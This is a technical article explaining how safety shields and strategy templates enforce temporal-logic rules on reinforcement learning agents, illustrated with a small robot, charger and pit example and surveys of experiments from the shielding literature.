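# Shields and strategy templates for reinforcement learning agents under temporal logic specifications

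## Models, specifications and what counts as a probability guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers often also want the agent to obey a rule. For example, a drone should never hit a building, and a warehouse robot should keep returning to its charger. A shield enforces such a rule by blocking or changing the agent's actions. Its designers compute it from a model of the environment and a statement of the rule in a formal language, most often linear temporal logic.

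Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, add a shield to the learning loop because algorithms that maximise reward do not necessarily guarantee safety, either during learning or in later use. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same problem for robots. An agent learns what its actions do by trying them, so some of the harm happens during training. Penalties for breaking the rule do not solve the problem, because a large enough reward elsewhere outweighs them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a simulated drone that delivers a package among buildings while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5%. Collisions reduced the agent's reward, but without a shield it still learned the shortest and narrowest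 route, with a relatively high risk of a crash.

### A robot, a charger and a pit

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy assigns a probability to each available action after every finite history of states and actions. It is memoryless if these probabilities depend only on the current state.

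An MDP and a policy together determine the probability of every finite run. Each step's probability is the probability that the policy picks the action times the probability that the action leads to the next state, and the run's probability is the product over its steps. These probabilities extend to a unique probability measure over infinite runs, so the probability that a robot keeps returning to its charger forever is well defined.

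A small example will serve for all the methods. A robot starts in Hall and moves among four states.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Charger | leave | Hall |
| Hall | work | Hall |
| Hall | go | Charger |
| Hall | shortcut | Ledge |
| Ledge | return | Hall with probability 0.9, Pit with probability 0.1 |
| Pit | wait | Pit |

The rule has two parts: never enter Pit, and visit Charger again and again. Only Hall offers a choice.

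Suppose that work earns a reward of 1, arriving on Ledge earns 5, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 (the discount factor). Working for ever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If falling into Pit carries a penalty c, the value V of taking the shortcut at every opportunity satisfies V = 5 − 0.09c + 0.729V, so V = (5 − 0.09c)/0.271. With c = 20, V is about 11.8, which is more than 10, so the best policy always takes the shortcut and eventually falls with probability one. With c = 30, V is about 8.5, so the best policy works in Hall for ever and never charges.

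A bonus for charging might fix the second failure, but the right penalty depends on the chance of a fall, which the designer may not know. If that chance were 0.01 instead of 0.1, c would have to exceed about 335. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that the difficulty is general. For a four-state environment and the goal "eventually reach b", they showed that every discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, favours the wrong policy for some transition probabilities. Because discounting makes late events nearly worthless, a policy that is certain to reach the goal but slow can score lower than one that either reaches it quickly or never does. The proof adapts to rules of the form "never do b".

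### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite runs. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are facts that hold or fail in each state. For the robot, the state names are enough to serve as propositions. Formulas combine propositions using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and temporal operators. X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before then. F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ means that φ holds now and at every later step.

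Operators nest. GF Charger requires that at every point of the run a visit to Charger still lies ahead, so the robot visits Charger infinitely often. The whole rule reads

G ¬Pit ∧ GF Charger.

The left half is a safety property: every run that violates it has a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates it. Such a beginning is called a bad prefix, the standard term that Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and "Hall, Ledge, Pit" is an example. The right half is a liveness property, which no finite run can violate. A robot that has worked a million steps without charging has not violated GF Charger, since it may charge at the next step.

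The everyday wording of a requirement is a poor guide to whether it is a safety property. "The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes" sounds like a wish for something good to happen, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts it as safety because, after thirty minutes without an arrival, the requirement has been violated. The distinction affects when a shield must act. To prevent a violation of G ¬Pit, a shield must act while the robot still has a safe choice, which may be well before the bad prefix is complete. It must block the shortcut in Hall, because on Ledge the robot has no choice left. With GF Charger, there may never be a last moment to act, since a robot that works in Hall forever violates the requirement even though it could still go and charge at every step. Strategy templates, which are sets of local conditions on actions, are one way to address this problem.

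### How history becomes part of the state

Some rules depend on more than where the robot is. Add, for the moment, the rule that after a visit to Ledge the robot must charge before it visits Ledge again:

G(Ledge → X((¬Ledge U Charger) ∨ G ¬Ledge)).

When the robot is in Hall, whether it may take the shortcut depends on where it has been, which the state "Hall" does not record. A finite automaton can keep track of this history. This one has three states, *clear*, *used* and *broken*, and reads the name of each place the robot enters. It moves from *clear* to *used*, or from *used* to *broken*, when it reads Ledge, and from *used* back to *clear* when it reads Charger. Otherwise it stays in its current state, so it never leaves *broken*.

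The states of the product of the MDP and the automaton are pairs (s, q), where s is an MDP state and q an automaton state. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), where q′ is the state that the automaton enters from q on reading s′. The shortcut leads from (Hall, *clear*) to (Ledge, *used*) and from (Hall, *used*) to (Ledge, *broken*). The rule about histories thus becomes a rule about states, that the robot must never enter a pair containing *broken*. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) explains that, for every policy, the probability of satisfying the formula in the MDP equals the probability of satisfying the automaton's condition in the product. A memoryless policy on the product is a finite-memory policy for the robot.

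For a safety formula, an automaton that recognises the bad prefixes is enough. Liveness requires an automaton that accepts or rejects infinite runs, commonly with a parity objective. Each state carries a number, often called a colour, and a run satisfies the objective if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention; some papers use the lowest number. Parity objectives can express every omega-regular objective, meaning every property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. This includes all of LTL.

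The robot's original rule needs no extra memory. The parity objective that expresses it gives Charger the number 2 and every other state the number 1. A run satisfies this objective exactly when it visits Charger infinitely often, and such a run never enters Pit, because Pit has no exit. A parity objective with only these two numbers is a Büchi objective.

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves on the same input, and it accepts a run if at least one sequence of moves meets its acceptance condition. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) stresses that on an MDP each move must be chosen as the run unfolds, using only the past. The right move may depend on future events. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) points out that the highest probability of acceptance in the product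 then need not match the highest probability of satisfying the specification in the MDP. Deterministic automata avoid this problem, as do some automata with limited nondeterminism.

Making an automaton deterministic can make it much larger. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, translate LTL into several types of automata at asymptotically optimal size, which for deterministic automata is up to doubly exponential in the length of the formula. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) reaches the same bound for deterministic parity automata when the formula may also refer to the past. The product multiplies the number of automaton states by the number of MDP states. This growth hardly matters for a rule as short as the robot's.

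Memory also lets rewards represent more objectives, within limits. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that fills up once and then stays away earns the same long-run average as a car that never fills up, so no such reward can distinguish them. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses this example to rule out memoryless rewards, then proves that a reward machine, which is a reward with finite internal memory, can represent any omega-regular objective if the agent maximises the long-run average. The memory has to track the states and actions of the particular environment. Alur and colleagues had already shown that no machine that reads only the propositions works for GF b in every environment.

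Even so, the agent learns the right policy only in the limit. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that, for any infinite-horizon LTL formula, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples calculated from the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. So even with the best available translation into rewards, we know little about what the agent will do at any given point in its training.

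### Winning region and minimal violation probability

Deciding what a shield should forbid requires knowing the winning region, which is the set of states from which some policy satisfies the objective. Anand and colleagues define a sure version, in which every run that the policy allows must satisfy the objective, and an almost-sure version, in which the runs must satisfy it with probability one.

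For the robot, both versions give the set containing Charger and Hall. Under the policy that always chooses go in Hall, the robot moves between these two states forever. The set excludes Pit, where the rule is already broken, and Ledge, whose only action may lead to Pit.

Sure and almost-sure winning would differ if go failed half the time and left the robot in Hall. An endless string of failures would then be possible but have probability zero, so Charger and Hall would leave the sure winning region and stay in the almost-sure one. This can happen only because the specification has a liveness part. For a safety property, sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide in a finite MDP, because a violating run contains a bad prefix and every finite run that the policy allows has positive probability.

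The winning region sorts states into two classes, which is too coarse once some risk is acceptable. The minimal violation probability V_min(s) is the probability of violation from state s under the safest possible policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define it for rules of the form "do not reach a bad state", as the infimum over all policies of the probability of reaching one. For the robot's G ¬Pit it satisfies

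V_min(Pit) = 1

V_min(Ledge) = 0.9 · V_min(Hall) + 0.1 · V_min(Pit)

V_min(Charger) = V_min(Hall)

V_min(Hall) = min{V_min(Hall), V_min(Charger), V_min(Ledge)}

The three terms in the last line belong to work, go and shortcut. These equations have many solutions, because Hall can take any value between 0 and 1 as long as Charger takes the same value and Ledge the corresponding mixture. The correct values are the smallest solution, which is 0 for Hall and Charger and 0.1 for Ledge. The policy that always chooses go achieves the 0, and the robot has no choice of action on Ledge, so the risk of 0.1 there is unavoidable. Adding GF Charger changes none of these values, because a robot that gets back to Hall can keep charging forever. In a finite MDP, the almost-sure winning region is the set of states where V_min is 0.

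### Four claims behind "with high probability"

The claim that an agent is safe, or safe "with high probability", means quite different things in different papers on safe reinforcement learning. For the robot, it could mean any of the following.

- Sure satisfaction: every possible run obeys the rule, as when the robot chooses go each time it is in Hall.
- Almost-sure satisfaction: the runs obey the rule with probability one, as when the robot in Hall tosses a fair coin between work and go, so that endless work remains possible but has probability zero.
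- Violation probability at most ν: the robot takes the shortcut once in its life and otherwise alternates between Hall and Charger, which meets the threshold ν = 0.1 and no smaller one.
- A guarantee with a stated confidence: an engineer who has seen 100 falls in 1,000 departures from Ledge can say with 99% confidence that the chance of a fall is at most 0.15, and hence that a single shortcut breaks the rule with a probability of at most 0.15.

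The threshold ν applies to the whole run. A robot that takes the shortcut k times falls with probability 1 − 0.9^k, so two shortcuts bring the risk to 0.19 and three to about 0.27. Limiting the risk to 0.1 per shortcut is therefore a much weaker guarantee than limiting it to 0.1 over the whole run.

In the engineer's claim, the 0.15 concerns what the robot may do, and the 99% concerns whether the sample was misleading. The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent trials. The impossibility result on learning LTL rules out guaranteeing, before any data come in, how many samples are needed for a nearly optimal policy. It does not rule out the engineer's claim, which reports only what the data at hand support, however little that is. By contrast, the claim about ν assumes that the transition probabilities in the model are exact. Sure and almost-sure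 satisfaction do not require this assumption, because in a finite MDP, whether some policy achieves them depends only on which transitions are possible. It makes no difference, for example, whether the chance of a fall from Ledge is 0.1 or 0.01.

Inconsistent notation makes the confusion worse. Mestres and colleagues use δ for the accepted probability of leaving the safe set, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use it for the confidence. In the shields that Heck and colleagues criticise, δ is a tolerance for single decisions.

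A limit on expected cost, the usual constraint in safe reinforcement learning, is not one of the four, and it can favour a robot that is more likely to fall. If an episode lasts 100 steps and each step in Pit costs 1, a robot that tries one shortcut at the very start falls with probability 0.1 and has an expected cost of 9.8. A robot that stays away from Ledge until the last twenty steps and then tries the shortcut nine times has a lower expected cost, about 7, but a 61% chance of ending in Pit. Counting the cost only once, on entry, would remove the discrepancy. Mestres and colleagues note that a suitable cost function can imply a bound on the probability, although the two formulations are not equivalent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists a stricter variant, in which the accumulated cost must stay below its limit with probability one.

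### Building the rule into training, or enforcing it from outside

Reward shaping adjusts the reward to favour safe actions, while constrained optimisation sets a limit on a separate measure of unsafe behaviour. Both put the rule into the training objective, so any assurance depends on how training went. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object that Lagrangian methods, which turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time. Mestres and colleagues partly address this by showing that, under their assumptions, the violation stays within a margin that depends on estimation bias and sampling error, with high probability over a fixed number of updates. They acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid robot and a drone do not meet all of the assumptions. A shield does not change the objective. It checks or restricts the choice of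 action at each step, whatever policy the agent has. Anand and colleagues point out that a shield that corrects a finished policy can often be replaced without retraining if the rule changes. However, shielding requires a model of the environment, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

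## Safety shields computed from a winning region

To enforce a safety rule such as G ¬Pit, a shield has to determine which actions keep the agent inside the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues compute these actions from the rule and a rough model of the environment before training. The same shield can therefore work with an agent that stores its values in a table or one that uses a neural network.

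### From a formula to a game

An algorithm first translates the safety formula into a deterministic automaton, which reads one observation and one action per step and enters an error state when the run violates the formula. The automaton for G ¬Pit needs only one ordinary state and the error state. Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The automaton for the valve has six states besides the error state because it has to count the seconds since the valve last moved.

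The designer then describes the environment with another automaton, the abstraction. It tracks only coarse observations, such as the water level to the nearest litre. It must be conservative, meaning that it permits every run the real environment can produce, though it may also permit runs that never occur. For the tank, the designer has to know that up to 1 litre per second flows out, and that between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The designer doesn't need to know any probabilities or how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn.

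The two automata define a safety game between the agent and the environment. A position g consists of a state of the specification automaton and a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks an observation l, the agent answers with an action a, and both automata move, giving the next position δ(g, l, a). The agent loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state while the environment has behaved as the abstraction permits. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the agent wins, because the guarantee covers only environments that fit the abstraction.

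### The fixed-point computation

The winning region of this game is the largest set of safe positions in which the agent can stay forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, start with all safe positions and repeatedly remove those from which the agent cannot avoid leaving the set:

W₀ = the set of all safe positions

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}

The sets can only shrink and the game is finite, so eventually a round removes nothing. The remaining positions form the winning region W. At position g, after observation l, the shield allows exactly the actions a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ W.

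The robot's MDP can serve as its own abstraction, and the positions are the four places. Let Post(s, a) be the set of states that action a reaches from s with positive probability. A state s remains after a round if it has at least one action a with Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ.

| Set | States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| W₀ | Charger, Hall, Ledge | Pit breaks the rule |
| W₁ | Charger, Hall | The only action on Ledge may lead to Pit |
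| W₂ | Charger, Hall | Both states have an action that stays inside W₁ |

The computation stops because W₂ = W₁. The shield allows the action leave in Charger and the actions work and go in Hall, and it blocks the shortcut. If a one-way corridor led from Hall to Ledge, the first round would keep the corridor and the second would remove it. The computation removes states backwards from the danger until it reaches the last state where the agent still has a safe choice.

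The tank example, whose game has 602 positions, requires more of this planning. If the valve closes when the level is about 3 litres, it must stay closed for three seconds, during which 3 litres may flow out. The shield therefore disables closing at that level, even though the tank might not run dry. It also prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

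With the shield, the robot no longer needs a penalty for falling, but it earns less reward. Without a shield or a penalty, taking the shortcut at every opportunity has a value of 5/0.271, or about 18.5, while the best shielded policy has a value of 10. Under that shielded policy, the robot works in Hall forever and never visits Charger, which G ¬Pit permits.

### Why the shield is correct and maximally permissive

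If the MDP is exact and the robot starts in W, the shield for a safety rule with ν = 0 blocks as little as any correct shield could.

*Correctness.* Every state in W has at least one allowed action, since otherwise the next round would have removed it. Every allowed action leads only to states in W. By induction, the run never gets stuck or leaves W, and no state in W breaks the rule.

The shield is maximally permissive. Every policy that satisfies the rule with ν = 0 uses only allowed actions, so the shield leaves it unchanged. To see why, suppose a policy takes a blocked action with positive probability. The first time it does so, the robot is still in W, and the action leads with positive probability to a state t outside W. If t breaks the rule, the violation is immediate. Otherwise, the computation removed t in some round k because every action available in t may lead to a state that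 was already outside the set. By induction on k, every policy starting from t reaches a violation within k steps with positive probability. The original policy therefore violates the rule with positive probability, so it does not satisfy the rule with ν = 0.

The induction covers policies that use memory or randomise, but it requires ν = 0. When ν > 0, a list of allowed actions for each state is not enough to leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

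For coarse abstractions, Alshiekh and colleagues prove a weaker property, which they call minimal interference. Whenever the shield blocks an action, there is some MDP, consistent with the abstraction and the run so far, in which that action makes a violation possible whatever the agent does next. The action may still be safe in the real environment. For example, if a building has one open ledge and one with a railing, and the abstraction labels both "Ledge", the shield blocks the way to both. A maximally permissive shield is therefore maximally permissive only relative to the model it is computed from.

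### An earlier route through permissive strategies

The idea of computing the safe choices first and then learning among them is slightly older than the term "shield" in reinforcement learning. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) also starts from a game against the environment. Wen et al. compute a strategy that may allow several actions in a state, delete the transitions it does not allow, and let a learner search the remaining game for the strategy with the highest reward. They call the computed strategy permissive if it always wins and includes every memoryless winning strategy, and maximally permissive if it includes every winning strategy, with or without memory.

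Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz showed in 2002 that maximally permissive strategies exist for safety formulas. Computing one can take doubly exponential time for a general formula. Wen and colleagues show that when the formula only restricts the initial state and relates each step to the next, as "never enter Pit" does, the time grows linearly with the number of transitions and the length of the formula. The permissive strategy then contains every winning strategy, so the learner can still find the best one.

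Experiments with this method used two robots that take turns moving on a square grid. The controlled robot must avoid collisions and earns a reward of 1 whenever it stands diagonally to the other robot, but it does not know this reward rule in advance. It learns with maximin-Q, a variant of Q-learning that maximises the reward against the worst possible opponent. On a 4 × 4 grid with a discount factor of 0.9, the learned values converged to 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which match the theoretical maximum for states zero, one, two and three steps away from a rewarded position. Enlarging the grid from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 increased the number of game states from 120 to 19,440, the time to compute the strategy from 0.1 to 300 seconds, and the learning time from about 4 to 772 seconds.

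Liveness rules have no maximally permissive strategy in general, because an agent may postpone a required visit for any finite time but not forever. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a deadline to the rule "visit one of two corners again and again", which turns it into a safety rule. On the 3 × 3 grid, raising the limit on the step counter from 4 to 20 increased the guaranteed reward from 8.09 to 9.86, where 10 is the maximum, but also increased the learning time from about 10 to 276 seconds. A permissive strategy for the original rule, without a deadline, reached only 5.74. The robot's designer could likewise require a visit to Charger at least every n steps, which would add a counter to the state.

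Alshiekh and colleagues criticise the earlier method for not working with function approximation, such as neural networks. They compute their own shield from the abstraction alone, so details of the environment that do not affect safety add no computation.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent the set of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield takes the agent's choice as an additional input and replaces it if it isn't allowed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines both as functions of the whole history of observations and actions, so the definitions cover rules that depend on past events, such as the one for the valve.

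In Hall, a pre-shield offers the agent only work and go, so the agent learns in a smaller MDP without the unsafe actions. A post-shield lets the agent propose the shortcut and then executes a different action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranking of several actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. The shield picks an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. An agent trained with Q-learning can rank actions by the values it stores for them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these values to select the best admissible action. A post-shield also works with a policy that has finished training, since the agent needs no information about the shield.

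When a shield overrides an action during training, it is unclear which action should get the credit. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey with experiments, distinguishes four ways to record such a step. Suppose the robot proposes the shortcut in Hall and the shield executes work instead. The table shows the value a Q-learning robot eventually assigns to the shortcut if work is worth 10 and p is the penalty for an override.

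| Scheme | What the agent records | Learned value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The shortcut earned 1 | 10 |
| Penalty | The shortcut earned 1 − p | 10 − p |
| Safe action | Work earned 1 | Stays at its initial value |
| Both | Work earned 1, and the shortcut earned 1 − p | 10 − p |

Under the naive scheme, the robot cannot distinguish the shortcut from work. This does no harm while the shield stays in place, because proposing either one has the same effect. Recording only the safe action is accurate, but the robot will keep proposing the shortcut if the shortcut started with a high value. A penalty gives the robot a reason to stop. It does not change the best achievable reward, because the robot can avoid the penalty by proposing work itself. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the robot may still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield must stay active.

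A shield preserves convergence under fairly mild conditions. The shield and environment together form a new MDP, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. The agent has to see the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the environment's state already determines it. An agent that sees only the water level could not tell why its command to close the valve sometimes works and sometimes does not. A post-shield must choose replacement actions from a probability distribution that does not change over time. If these conditions hold and the abstraction is exact, the agent converges to the best policy that never breaks the rule. This result holds only in the limit and under the learning algorithm's own assumptions. For deep reinforcement learning, Krasowski and colleagues found little theory on whether corrected actions also require corrected gradients.

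### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four small problems. Two were grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. The 9 × 9 grid contained walls and four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The 15 × 9 grid had a moving opponent. On an ordinary desktop computer, computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the 9 × 9 grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions did not reach the highest reward that the others achieved.

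On the larger grid, the researchers compared robots that ranked one action with robots that ranked three, each with and without a penalty for overridden proposals. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the shortest path. Since the penalty does not change the best achievable reward, it must have affected how the robot explored or how quickly it learned.

In the next problem, a neural network drove a simulated car clockwise around a block by choosing among eight headings. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall closer than 60 pixels, and the shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine. The shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from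 surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations without noticeably changing the score. For the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

These results showed that the construction works and can speed up learning, but they provide little evidence about large systems. The grid-world abstractions were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield read its inputs from the simulator's internal state, while the agent received only the screen as input.

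### Masking, replacing and projecting

Later work distinguishes three ways to modify an agent's choice. Masking, the usual form of a pre-shield, sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and rescales the rest. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that is picked at random or fixed in advance. Projection substitutes the closest safe action, which requires a measure of distance between actions.

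These changes lead to different behaviour even when they allow the same actions. If the robot's policy in Hall gives work a probability of 0.3, go 0.2 and the shortcut 0.5, masking the shortcut yields 0.6 for work and 0.4 for go. Replacing the shortcut with a random allowed action yields 0.55 and 0.45, and always replacing it with go yields 0.3 and 0.7. Projection suits continuous actions such as a steering angle, but it has no obvious meaning here because neither work nor go is closer to the shortcut.

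Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They gave all methods the same safe set and ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. All shielded agents stayed safe, while the unshielded ones still committed some violations after training had converged. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward and overrode fewer actions than projection did.

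This ranking does not carry over directly to problems like the robot's. For continuous actions, the masking method in the test could only handle sets of safe actions shaped like a box with the same centre as the full action space. When the true set had another shape, the mask had to exclude some safe actions. This problem does not arise with a finite list of actions, where Krasowski and colleagues describe masking as easy to implement and effective. However, masking has to check every action, while replacement needs only one known safe action.

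Adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides for both replacement and projection. In the 2018 grid world, by contrast, the penalised robots missed the shortest path. The two studies used different tasks and learning algorithms, so neither shows whether a penalty helps in general. Recording the executed safe action helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because replacement often executes actions that the agent would rarely have chosen. Some algorithms, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), assume that their data come from the current policy, and such actions violate that assumption.

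Projection can replace several different unsafe actions with the same safe one. If steering up to 20 degrees to the left is safe, for example, proposals of 25, 40 and 90 degrees all become 20 degrees and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 25 was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two ways to train with projection. The first treats the projection as part of the environment, so the agent learns about it only through its effects. The second builds the projection into the policy and passes the learning signal back through it. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same for both, but aliasing harms the second approach more because parts of the gradient vanish. A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions restores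 the missing information. With improvements of this kind, the second approach matched or beat the first in a range of environments.

### Training with a shield and running without one

Adding a shield only after training can hurt an agent's performance. Most post-shields intervene only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this may force the agent into safe but poor behaviour. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a pre-shield did better than agents that trained freely and received a post-shield afterwards. The pre-shielded agents had learned a nearly optimal policy within the shield's limits, while the others might have come to rely on actions that the shield later blocked.

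Training with a shield can also make a hard task learnable. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested pre-shields in grid worlds. In one, the agent could slip into lava, and the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. In another, an adversary chased the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to escape, so its reward stayed low, whereas the shielded agent could concentrate on its task. The benefit depends on the quality of the restrictions. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) used masks to encode human rules of thumb. The masks helped most early in training, but overly strict ones kept the agent from learning an optimal policy. A maximally permissive safety shield with an exact model avoids this problem because it never blocks an action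 that an optimal safe policy needs.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shielded agents earned more reward during training than an unshielded one, but the unshielded agent did best when the researchers then ran each policy for 1,000 games without a shield. Even shielded agents that had received a reward of −100 for every blocked action did worse. The researchers suspect that this is because the penalty punished actions that might lead to a violation later, whereas the unshielded agent had experienced the actions that caused violations immediately.

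*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes removing the shield gradually, by applying it at each step with a probability that falls over time. The agent then begins to experience the consequences of unsafe actions while it still has some protection. This makes sense only where occasional violations are acceptable, for example because the shield was stricter than necessary.

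Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) studied why masks help neural networks and why removing them hurts in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. In their example, an agent must walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. Descending is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because the network shares parameters between states, the probability also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. For a simplified network, they prove that the probability of descending at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the accumulated effect of the updates. With ten actions and K = 5, that is less than 0.1%. A mask prevents this by excluding the useless action from the updates in the corridor.

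The proof assumes that every invalid action is worse than some valid one. This assumption suits impossible actions, such as climbing a missing staircase, better than it suits the actions many safety rules forbid. The robot's shortcut is a safety problem because it earns a high reward, and unmasked training without a penalty would make the robot more likely to take it.

More generally, a network trained with a mask gets no signal for learning where the blocked actions are invalid. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore train the network to predict the mask as well, and use the prediction when the true mask is unavailable. In their tests, this lowered performance only slightly, from 43.9 to 43.2. For a safety rule, though, replacing a computed mask with a learned prediction loses the proof of safety, because one wrong prediction in Hall is enough to let the robot take the shortcut.

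## Strategy templates as descriptions of many winning policies

A shield for G ¬Pit only has to keep the robot inside the winning region. The full rule, G ¬Pit ∧ GF Charger, has the same winning region, but a robot that works in Hall forever stays inside it without ever charging. Blocking work would exclude valid policies, because the robot can work any finite number of times before each charge and still satisfy the rule. A strategy template therefore describes what the robot must do in the long run as well as what it must never do.

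### Why liveness has no largest set of allowed actions

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) compares strategies by the sets of runs they allow. There, a strategy may allow several moves at each point, depending on the history, and it wins if every run it allows satisfies the objective. Suppose the robot had a largest winning strategy, which allows every run that any winning strategy allows. For each n, the policy that works n times and then always chooses go is winning, so the largest strategy would have to allow the robot to work again after any number of work steps. But a strategy that allows every step of a run allows the whole run, so it would also allow the robot to work forever. That violates GF Charger, so no largest winning strategy exists.

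Bernet and colleagues proved for parity games in general that a largest winning strategy exists only if every infinite run inside the winning region satisfies the objective, in which case the game is essentially a safety game.

As a substitute, they looked for a winning strategy that allows all the runs of every memoryless winning strategy. Their construction adds a counter to the game for each odd number, which records how often the run has visited states with that number since it last visited a state with a more important even number. The run loses if a counter exceeds the total number of states with its odd number. A memoryless winning strategy stays within this limit, because exceeding it would repeat a state and so allow a losing loop. The result is a safety game, much like the one Wen and colleagues obtained by adding a deadline. The robot's model has three states other than Charger,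 so the construction permits at most two work steps between charges.

Covering the memoryless strategies is a weak requirement here. The robot's only memoryless winning strategy always chooses go, so a strategy that never lets the robot work would meet this requirement. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead measured permissiveness by the average number or weight of the transitions that a strategy blocks.

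### Unsafe edges, co-live edges and live groups

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) describes winning strategies by conditions on edges. An edge is a move from one state to another, and the formula e is true whenever the run takes edge e. Each action in Hall leads to a different state, so the action's name can stand for its edge.

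| Part | Condition | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe edges | The run never takes them | G ¬e for every unsafe edge e |
| Co-live edges | The run takes them only finitely often | FG ¬e for every co-live edge e |
| Live groups | If the run visits a source state of the group infinitely often, it takes an edge of the group infinitely often | GF src(H) → GF H for every live group H |

Here src(H) means that the run is in a state where some edge of H begins, and H means that it takes one of these edges. For the robot, shortcut is unsafe and go forms a live group on its own:

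G ¬shortcut ∧ (GF Hall → GF go).

Every run from Charger or Hall that satisfies this formula also satisfies the rule. Without the shortcut, the robot never leaves these two states, and it visits Hall infinitely often because Charger leads straight back there. The live group then makes the robot choose go infinitely often.

The template allows the robot to work a hundred times before each charge. It also allows the robot to work n times before the nth charge, which would eventually violate any fixed deadline. A robot that chooses between work and go by tossing a fair coin follows the template with probability one, which is the relevant standard for randomised policies.

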